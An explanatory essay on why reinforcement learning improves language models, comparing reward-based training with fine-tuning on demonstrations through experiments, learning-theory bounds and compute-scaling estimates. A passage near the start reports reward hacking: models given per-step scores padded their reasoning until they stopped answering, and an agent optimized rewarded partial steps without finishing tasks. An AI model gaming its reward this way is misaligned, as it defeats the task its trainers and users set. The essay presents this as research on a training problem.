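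Ahmad Beirami, another researcher, disputed the other side of the comparison, the amount of information in an example. If a random attempt succeeds with probability α, an example of a success carries log₂(1/α) bits about how to do the task, regardless of the example's length. By this count, a 10,000-token solution that the model would have found once in 1,000 attempts carries about 10 bits, compared with 30,000 at Ord's 3 bits per token. Most of those 30,000 bits would concern the wording of that particular solution, so counting every token greatly exaggerates how much an example teaches about the task. If a trainer has to find the example by sampling from the model, the information per attempt is again at most one bit.

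Susan Zhang, also an AI researcher, pointed out that the limit of one bit comes from scoring a rollout only once. With T separate pass-or-fail checks along the way, a rollout could carry up to T bits. Schulman agrees that the limit isn't a fundamental property of RL and may apply only to policy-gradient methods. But extra scores give the model more ways to cheat. When each reasoning step earned a score, Gernitis's model learned to write more and more steps, until it stopped giving answers and its accuracy fell to zero. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* reports dropping a reward for partly finished rollouts because the agent optimized the rewarded parts instead of completing the task.

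The proof of the one-bit limit in *sft v rl* also doesn't cover agents that find part of the answer during a rollout. It assumes that a rollout is independent of the correct answer until the score arrives, which is reasonable for a model that solves a mathematics problem without tools. But an agent that runs a test or opens a file may learn part of the answer and act on it, so the update can contain information that didn't come from the score. The score still decides whether training reinforces those actions. An ordinary policy gradient doesn't train the model to predict what its tools will return, and Thinking Machines notes that methods that do learn to predict observations might get much more from each episode. For example, a failed software task may produce hundreds of error messages, each with some information about why the agent failed, but only a single score of zero.

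## Why does reinforcement learning improve language models so quickly?

RL often takes a language model from barely managing a kind of task to completing it nearly every time within a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. Some models improve a lot within ten steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that RL seems as if it should be slower than pretraining, since a rollout's score carries far less information per token than ordinary text does. Millidge had at first accepted that argument and found RL's continuing success mysterious.

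An RL step involves more data than the word "step" suggests. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,024 rollouts per step, each up to 3,072 tokens long, so ten steps used about 10,000 rollouts and up to 31 million tokens. But those rollouts provide at most about 10,000 bits of information about what earns a reward. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, pretraining would provide as much information from about 3,400 tokens, or a few pages of text.

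### Few bits, but about the task

Millidge's explanation starts with pretraining, which teaches a model to predict every token, even though most tokens have little to do with whether a task succeeds. The gradient contains a component that would make the model better at the task, but the components for everything else outweigh it. An RL reward measures the outcome the trainer wants, so its few bits of information all concern that outcome.

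Something similar happens when developers suddenly lower the learning rate late in pretraining. Smaller updates average out more of the noise, and the model's errors drop sharply within hundreds to thousands of steps, about as quickly as RL produces its gains. That improvement is spread across all the skills involved in predicting text, so no single task improves much. RL concentrates its improvement on one kind of task, which Millidge thinks is why RL-trained models are so uneven in ability.

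RL also works quickly because the base model is already close to the solution. It can already use the language, recall the facts and carry out most of the individual steps, so RL has to change it only slightly, in a precise direction. A few thousand bits can be enough for that, though a model could never learn English from so few. So Millidge accepts the bit count and disputes only what people infer from it.

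Millidge calls the account speculative, and its claim that an RL bit is "all signal" is too strong. The reward measures only performance on the task, but the update also reinforces steps that made no difference, so the update can be very noisy even if the reward is exactly right.

### Is it enough to train on successes?

If RL's advantage comes from its objective, RL should work better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains a model on its own successful rollouts. In RFT, the trainer samples many attempts, keeps the ones that pass and trains the model to predict every token in them. Both methods start from the same model, so neither starts closer to the solution. Judged by the number of bits in the training signal, RFT should do much better than RL, but Millidge says that in practice it does worse.

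Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared RFT and GRPO on counting problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. In each problem, the model applies a few filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers and reports a result such as the median. Each method had 19,200 rollouts on the easy and mixed prompts. Chaudhry searched over nine settings for RFT on each set of prompts, but used one standard recipe for GRPO.

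| Training prompts | Base model | After RFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 67.3% | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 67.3% | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solved | 67.3% | 66.9% | 77.8% |

GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than RFT, which barely changed the base model's score. On the easy prompts, RFT did worse despite training on nearly four times as many tokens (47 million versus 12 million). GRPO's gain depended on rewarding correct answers. When Chaudhry assigned rewards at random, accuracy fell to 47.7%, and when the model was rewarded only for stating an answer in the right form, accuracy was 63.7%.

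These results fit Millidge's claim, but the two objectives are closer than his account implies. If p is the pass rate and the rollouts come fresh from the current model, the average direction of the successes is:

E[ ∇ log π(τ) | success ] = ∇p / p

On average, the first update of RFT follows the gradient of log p, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also uses, so it points in a direction that raises the expected reward. The effects of incidental wording in the successful rollouts cancel out over enough samples.

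RFT falls behind for two other reasons. First, its rollouts are stale after the first update because they come from an earlier version of the model, and training on them repeatedly also teaches the model their incidental features. Second, RFT discards the failures. GRPO compares successes with failures, so the effect of a habit that is equally common in both cancels within a single group, whereas in RFT it cancels only over many batches.

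If this is right, fresher rollouts should shrink the gap, and they do. When Chaudhry ran RFT in three rounds, sampling from the improved model each time, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sampled new rollouts at every iteration from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Its best success-only method, which also corrects for slightly stale rollouts, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three tests from 23.6% to 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. The success-only method improved faster for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

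Part of the gap in Chaudhry's experiment may also come from the mix of rollouts. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but only 7% of the successes that RFT trained on, because the base model rarely solved them. GRPO sampled every prompt equally often and raised accuracy on hard test problems from 29% to 58%. Limiting the number of successes per prompt might have helped RFT.

Learning from failures also helps when a rollout can succeed despite bad steps. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify strings of symbols under known rules, so that a program could check every step. The reward depended only on the final symbol. RFT improved faster at first and then leveled off. It kept imitating invalid steps that happened to occur in successful solutions, whereas GRPO suppressed them because they were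 more common in failures.

Agents' rollouts are long and full of such steps. *EvoCUA* (2026), a system for training agents to operate computers, has a second model find redundant steps in successful rollouts and exclude them from training. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar judge to train on the good steps in failed rollouts, which ordinary RFT can't use. For agents, RFT seems most useful as preparation for RL. *T²PO* (2026) reports that one pass of RFT gave RL a good start by reducing malformed actions, but that too much RFT weakened the model's reasoning and made the later RL less effective.

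### One training example

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one did no better on MATH500 and raised the six-test average to 35.9%.

Another effective example asks for the speed of the wind on a sail. The answer in the dataset is 12.8, but the correct value is about 12.7. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%. RL on this problem could therefore teach the model little about it except the wrong rounding, yet accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.0%.

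Reinforcement learning on one example is extremely efficient in its use of data, but the improvement per rollout is quite ordinary. The best score with the sail problem came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million rollouts, which is more than a third of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. By then the model's answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, although its answers to test problems remained normal.

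Much of the gain also needed no reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model with only an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output whether or not it is correct. After 20 steps, accuracy on MATH500 was 63.4%. The base model had been losing points for reasons such as never stating a final answer, and they acknowledge that fixing the format accounts for a large part of many of the improvements. Training with both the reward and the bonus brought accuracy to 74.8%, about 11 points higher than with the bonus alone. The reward accounted for a larger share of the gain on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the scores were 6.7% before training, 8.8% with the bonus alone and 17.5% with both.

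The result also depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average across six tests rose only from 17.5% to 19.0% with one example, and to 19.8% with 1,209 examples. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that a single well-chosen mathematics problem could also improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem about a sail contains no chemistry, so RL probably brought out abilities the base model already had.

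### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is all that current RL does. They compared models' pass@k before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 test problems during GRPO training.

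| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the chance of solving a problem on one try, but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 tries. Most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps, as we would expect if RL first reinforces the successes that are easiest to make common.

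Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at high k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Five of the six problems they could judge had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The sample is small, but the pattern was the same on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

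In several 2026 experiments, base models could already solve nearly all the problems tested when given many attempts. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model solved 98% of problems within 64 attempts, slightly more than any model trained with GRPO. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

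In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that RL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

Those changes are hard to replace with a simple rule. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The RL model also writes "Wait" far more often, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% of tokens is roughly 250 choices per answer, and the right choice depends on the context. This supports Millidge's view that RL moves a model a short distance in a precise direction. Hard problems do require more change, however, than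 the single opening word that was enough in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*.

Replies to Yue and colleagues rely on longer training and on tasks that the base model does badly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a project in which extended RL training expanded the range of two-dimensional letter puzzles that models could solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* also describes training in stages, which reached a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic puzzles designed to require unfamiliar strategies. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

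The clearest counterexample is the symbol-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, because they knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. The model had learned to apply one rule at a time, and solving the harder problems that way would have taken more than the 256 tokens it was allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which it then reused.

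They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. Before RL, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that it had not been shown or required to use in training, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

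The model built these shortcuts from steps it already knew, and an artificial token limit had put the problems out of reach, so RL didn't have to discover an unknown rule. But the shortcuts were new procedures, and the experiment therefore refutes the strong claim that RL can only make existing solutions more frequent.

Making a rare success reliable is a large practical gain for someone delegating work, even if reinforcement learning adds no new ability. The dispute over whether it adds new abilities matters more for tasks that today's agents never complete.

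### The starting pass rate and mid-training

The two sides' results are compatible because their models started from different pass rates. Before RL, Yue and colleagues' model could already solve 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, which left almost no room for new abilities to show. The model in the rewriting experiment initially solved none of the hardest problems, but it could still improve because 60% of its training problems fit within the token limit. RL could reward success on those problems, and the skills it strengthened helped the model solve harder ones.

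A simplified calculation shows how strongly the starting pass rate affects training time. Suppose one adjustable number, z, sets the pass rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). RL follows the gradient of p, which is p(1 − p) and is close to zero when the model nearly always fails. Training on supplied correct examples follows the gradient of log p, which is 1 − p and is close to 1 in that case. The table gives the relative training time to reach a 50% pass rate with equal learning rates.

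| Starting pass rate | Training on reward | Training on correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 10.2 |

If the starting pass rate is ten times lower, training with reward alone takes about ten times as long. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would reduce this to three or four times as long, but only if its groups are large enough to contain a success. With correct examples, the lower starting rate adds only two or three units of time. These numbers are only illustrative, since a real model has billions of parameters and examples rarely match exactly what it needs to do, but they show why it makes sense to raise a very low pass rate with examples and a moderate one with reward.

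Developers do this through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model still predicts tokens, but in data that resembles the tasks RL will train it on. For agents, this might include records of tool calls, their results and the corrections that followed, which are scarce in ordinary internet text. Millidge says the purpose of mid-training is to make some rollouts succeed, so that there is something to reward, and to reduce how much RL has to change the model. The AliceAI comparison of base models with and without agentic data is direct evidence that such data helps.

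The form of the data may matter as well as the amount. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two models on datasets with the same share of simplifying steps, but these steps tended to follow one another in the first dataset and were more scattered in the second. RL developed useful shortcuts much more readily in the model pretrained on the first dataset. If the same is true of agents, complete records of someone working through a problem would prepare a model better than the same number of isolated tool calls.

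### Learning games from scratch

The RL systems that learned Atari games and Go without human examples had no such preparation, so they had to learn all their skills from reward. A person can pick up a simple Atari game in minutes, but an agent starting from nothing needs far more play. Millidge's explanation is that the person already knows how to see, move and pursue a goal, and so, like a pretrained language model, needs only a small adjustment. He also thinks the lack of information explains why making these networks larger helped so little.

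Agents could learn games from scratch because games have few actions and frequent rewards. An Atari agent that presses buttons at random will sometimes score a point, and in self-play one side usually wins. A language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at every step, so an untrained one would practically never produce a working program. Yue and colleagues call pretraining a double-edged sword because it makes success frequent enough for RL to work but also keeps the model's attempts close to what it has already seen. Attempts that stray far from that usually fail.

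Go also shows that reward alone can produce abilities that no person had demonstrated. Since reward itself doesn't confine a model to what it could already do, RL in language models is limited by how hard it is to find the first successes.

### Which tasks can agents learn quickly?

Nearly all of these experiments used small models that produced a single answer, so applying their results to agents requires some extrapolation. But agents also need occasional successes to learn from. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a constant hazard rate. On four-hour tasks, it would succeed 6% of the time, and about 40% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. On ten-hour tasks, it would succeed 0.1% of the time, and fewer than 1% of groups would contain a success. With RL, the agent could improve quickly on the four-hour tasks but would learn almost nothing from the ten-hour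 ones.

If training on shorter tasks raised the horizon to four hours, the pass rate on ten-hour tasks would rise to 18%, making them good training material too. An agent could progress to harder tasks this way, as the model did in the rewriting experiment, without ever needing a lucky success on a task far beyond its ability. But this depends on shorter tasks teaching what longer ones require. If a month-long project requires a skill that no one-day task exercises, such as noticing that a three-week-old plan no longer makes sense, success on one-day tasks would leave the project's pass rate near zero, and RL would have no successes to reinforce.

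## What does learning theory prove about rewards and demonstrations?

Sample complexity is the number of examples or attempts that guarantees a learner will do nearly as well as possible. A typical theorem gives the amount of data that keeps the learner within ε of the best possible performance with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the acceptable shortfall and δ is the acceptable risk. An upper bound shows that some method succeeds with a given amount of data, and a lower bound shows that every method needs at least a certain amount on the hardest problems of a given kind. Some lower bounds for RL grow exponentially with the length of the task, and these come from tasks that resemble a combination lock.

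### The combination lock

Suppose a lock has H dials with A positions each, and only one of the A^H combinations opens it. Someone who finds out only whether the lock opened has to try combinations one by one. With ten positions per dial, four dials take up to 10,000 tries and eight take up to 100 million. One demonstration reveals the answer in either case. If each dial clicked at its correct position, eight dials would take at most 80 tries.

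*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that RL can need exponentially many attempts at a task for which the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially. The agent starts at the root of a tree with H levels and goes left or right at each one, and only one endpoint has a reward. Finding it reliably takes on the order of 2^H attempts, or A^H if there are A choices at each level. A complete map of the tree doesn't help, because the agent still doesn't know where the reward is. RL needs exponentially many attempts even with a perfect representation, meaning a set of features from which a simple linear rule could pick the best action every time. In supervised learning, such features would keep the number of examples modest.

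*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) compares RL and imitation on a similar tree with random penalties at the endpoints. It measures regret, which is how much worse a learner does in total than the best policy over N attempts. If the tree has S positions, the regret of any RL algorithm grows at least as fast as √(SN), so its average shortfall stays large until it has made more attempts than there are positions. A learner that can consult an expert has a total regret on the order of ln S, because one answer at the root rules out half the tree. For a tree with 20 levels, S is about a million and ln S is about 14. However, the expert gives the long-run penalty for every available action, which is more information than a demonstration provides.

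All of these results are worst cases. Du and colleagues argue that theirs isn't a rare exception, because almost any choice of features leaves the tree just as hard. That shows the features are typical, but the tree itself is unusual because experience on one path doesn't help on any other. A coding agent gets much more useful feedback when it can see that its program passes 19 tests and fails one.

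### Does a longer task need more attempts?

RL does far better when different attempts pass through the same situations, because the agent can learn what each action does in each situation and combine what it has learned. For problems with S situations, or states, and A actions, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors:

samples = SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

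A sample here is one observed step. The discount factor, γ, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the task. If the length grows tenfold and ε stays the same, the agent needs a thousand times as many samples, which is steep growth but polynomial rather than exponential.

Much of this growth comes from measuring ε in absolute units of reward. If the agent can earn a reward at every step, the possible total grows with the length of the task, so a fixed ε becomes a smaller fraction of that total and is harder to meet. If ε is instead a fixed percentage of the possible total, a task ten times as long needs only ten times as many samples. Each attempt also contains ten times as many steps, so by this rough count the number of attempts hardly changes.

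Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, asked whether long tasks are still harder once the theory removes such effects. They conjectured that even with the total reward fixed, the number of attempts would have to grow polynomially with the length of the task. The conjecture was false, because for a fixed number of states and actions, the number need grow only with the logarithm of the length.

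Policy gradients have no fixed penalty for length either. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that the noise in their updates depends on the baseline, on which rollouts occur and on how the effects of different actions are correlated, rather than on length alone.

These results don't carry over directly to language models, because the number of states doesn't stay fixed. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a tree in which every partial text is a separate state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. A guarantee proportional to S is useless at that size, so a language model has to generalize from texts it has seen to texts it hasn't. The theorem by Du and colleagues shows that good features alone don't ensure that a model can generalize this way from rewards.

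### How imitation errors compound

A demonstration solves the lock because the learner only has to repeat it. Most tasks vary, so a learner also has to generalize from demonstrations, and a mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that its errors can compound, so the bound on regret grows with the square of the task's length.

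For example, suppose a learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from the expert at each step, and once it does, it gets every remaining step wrong. On average, it gets about 5 steps wrong in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an interactive method called DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the labels so far, including those for situations it could have reached only through its own mistakes.

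*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives DAgger's shortfall as roughly μH · log|Π|/n, where H is the length of the task, n is the number of episodes, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If μ is small, the shortfall grows only in proportion to H. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, μ can be as large as H, and the shortfall can again grow with the square of H. For example, DAgger could teach an agent to recover from a bad edit to a program, but not to take back an email it has already sent.

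Foster and colleagues also found that plain imitation is better than its reputation. If the learner uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do when they train on the next token, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, which is 1 for a pass-or-fail task. If it takes 1,000 bits to pick out one policy from the set, about 111,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a success rate within five percentage points of the expert's. The bound doesn't include H, the number of steps, so this holds whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

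The older analysis bounded the error rate per step and then multiplied it by the damage each error could do. Foster and colleagues instead consider the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. Until their first disagreement, both go through the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. Longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from, which can lower the error rate per step enough to offset the additional opportunities for error.

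The result has three conditions: the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, the learner must use the same parameters at every step, and the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows with H if the second or third condition fails.

| Expert and learner | One pass-or-fail reward | A reward at every step |
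|---|---|---|
| Consistent expert, shared parameters | No growth | H |
| Consistent expert, separate parameters for each step | H | H² |
| Variable expert, shared parameters | No growth | H² |

Language models share parameters across steps, but the other conditions are doubtful when the models imitate people. Human demonstrators vary, so halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. People also act on things the model can't see, such as a conversation in the corridor, so the model may have no policy that matches theirs. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, imitators of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

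### When checking is easier than doing

Imitation aims only to match the expert, so RL has an obvious advantage if the reward can identify something better than any demonstration. RL's advantage is less clear when the reward comes from data the model could imitate directly. This happens when developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can't add any information about people's preferences beyond what the data already contains.

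Swamy and colleagues proved that training a reward model on preferences and then using it to train the policy leads to exactly the same policy as training directly on the preferences, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training is perfect. Yet in their summarization experiments, using a reward model won by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o. Both methods started from the same model, learned from the same human preferences and used the same optimizer.

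Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations and found the most support for the idea that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognize a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to choose the right direction in every cell. If a network can learn the simple checker from fewer examples, the second stage only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple checker.

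The explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when checking is as hard as doing, and it did in two experiments. With two-word summaries, which are nearly as easy to write as to judge, the detour gained at most about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the score was the overlap with a particular human-written summary. A checker for that score must contain the human summary, so producing the summary is no harder than checking it. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on long agent tasks, but they didn't test any. Their equivalence result is a theorem, but the explanation assumes that real networks learn simple checkers from fewer examples.

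Agents have a further advantage when a program supplies the reward. Each score then adds information that the demonstrations didn't contain, and the developers don't have to train a checker. But an easy check is not enough by itself. For example, it is easy to check whether a lock has opened, yet RL that searches blindly has almost no chance of opening one.

### Coverage

RL also needs coverage, meaning that the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nearly every sample-complexity bound is a product of three factors: how well the data cover the desired behavior, how complex the problem is and how demanding the goal is. An agent can create its own coverage in small problems by exploring, but a language model can't explore 10⁵⁰ texts, so its coverage has to come from earlier training.

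*The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes coverage as necessary and sufficient for RL and best-of-N sampling (generating N answers and keeping the best) to succeed. Its main theorems, which concern pretraining, show that next-token training improves coverage faster than it reduces the model's average error in predicting text. This may be why that error can predict poorly how well RL will work.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how much coverage matters in a simplified language model. Its features are fixed, and only the last layer learns. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, N tokens long, from a vocabulary of k tokens. A margin, γ, measures how clearly the features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. To reach an error rate of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, the model needs:

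- 1/(γ²ε) examples if it sees the correct answers
- (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² scored attempts if it finds out only whether the whole answer is right, where α is the base model's probability of giving the right answer
- at most (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² scores if it gets one after every token

The table applies these formulas to an error rate of 1%, with 20-token answers and a vocabulary of ten.

| Feedback | Base model's chance of a right answer | Examples or scores needed, times 1/γ² |
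|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Any | 100 |
| Pass or fail | 10% | 110 |
| Pass or fail | 1% | 200 |
| Pass or fail | 0.01% | 10,100 |
| Pass or fail | No better than guessing | 10²⁰ |
| Score after every token | No better than guessing | 300 |

At a 1% pass rate, RL needs only twice as many attempts as supervised learning needs examples, even though a correct label carries 82 times as much information as the average pass-or-fail result. RL needs so few attempts because the model needs only about 1/γ² corrections in total. Whenever the model gets a prompt wrong, RL samples from the base model until it finds the right answer, which takes about 1/α attempts. The model then learns from that answer as if someone had supplied it. Most of the other attempts are on prompts the model already gets right. Most examples in supervised learning are also on such prompts, where labels carry little information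 too.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also proved nearly matching lower bounds, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the dependence on 1/α. The base model also has to reach α on nearly every prompt. If it does no better than guessing on 5% of prompts, the error rate of pass-or-fail RL can stay at about 5% unless it makes around k^N attempts. For the hardest problems, any pretraining that gave enough coverage for RL to reach a given error rate would already have brought the error close to that rate, so RL could add almost nothing.

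That last result is much more pessimistic than experience with real models, where RL often doubles or triples pass rates. Real problems may have many correct solutions, and what a model learns on easy prompts can raise its chances on hard ones, as in the symbol-rewriting experiment. Neither is possible in the worst-case problems. Still, the basic pattern does appear in real models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model first shown the correct derivation quickly reached about 85% exact matches with RL, while the unmodified base model stalled near 10%.

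A score after every token removes the exponential growth, but the theorem assumes a scorer that always judges correctly whether a partial answer is still right, which is practically an answer key. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) studies imperfect scorers that guide a model's sampling rather than its training. In the worst case, sampling time still grows exponentially with length unless the scorer's Bellman error is small. Roughly, this means that its score for a partial answer must be close to the average of its scores one step later.

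### Which kind of inefficiency is a theorem?

RL can provably need exponentially more attempts than imitation needs demonstrations. The proofs assume that the agent starts with no useful idea of the answer and that partial progress gives it no hint. An untrained language model is roughly in this position, and a trained agent may be too on a task it never completes. A pass-or-fail score provably carries at most one bit, but this doesn't imply that RL needs many more attempts than supervised learning needs examples. In the model that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu studied, RL needs at most about twice as many, provided the starting pass rate is at least as high as the target error rate. It is unknown whether any result this favorable holds for large networks.

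Longer tasks are harder mainly because length reduces coverage: even a small error rate per step makes success on a long task rare. None of these theorems shows that a task needs more attempts simply because it is longer.

The theorems are about the number of attempts and demonstrations, not the computation or human time each one takes. Longer attempts use more computation, and a demonstration of a month-long project takes a person a month.

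## How much more does reinforcement learning yield with more compute?

Developers can improve a language model by using more compute for RL during training, or for inference, when the model answers. Reasoning for longer uses more inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. Matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. If these estimates are right, RL improved models with little compute in 2024 and 2025 only because companies had used so little for it before.

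### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord reaches these figures in four steps:

1. In September 2024, OpenAI released two charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, against compute, on a logarithmic scale that covers a factor of 100. With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%.
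2. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two. This assumes that the RL line stays straight all the way from 20% to 80%.
3. A later chart covers the RL training of both o1 and o3. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, which supports the assumption.
4. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, found that 1,000 times more inference compute gives about the same gain as 100 times more training compute, which is roughly what separated each GPT generation from the next. Doubling those three tenfold increases in inference gives six for RL, or a factor of 1,000,000. This assumes that both exchange rates hold for other models and tasks, and that one can combine them.

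The 10,000 figure is a round number. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL compute at the rate in the o1 chart, and about 7,400 times more at the rate in the o3 chart. The million figure is much less certain. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, it would fall to about 32,000.

Ord also compares how many tokens different models need to reach the same accuracy. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens, which fits the estimate. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, but this isn't an independent check because Ord only supposes that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3.

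### How large is RL's share of training?

Companies disclose little about how much compute they spend on RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the model used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

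The table shows how much a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training if pretraining stays the same.

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before scaling up reinforcement learning became too expensive. For Grok 4, a gain as large as the one between GPT generations would require replacing every GPU in xAI's data center with five new data centers, and using five years of the world's electricity.

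### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that extra inference often beats extra RL on tasks that a model can solve by reasoning for longer. But RL also lets models do things they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's tasks. Ord's exchange rate doesn't measure the value of RL on those tasks, because no amount of inference would have achieved the same result.

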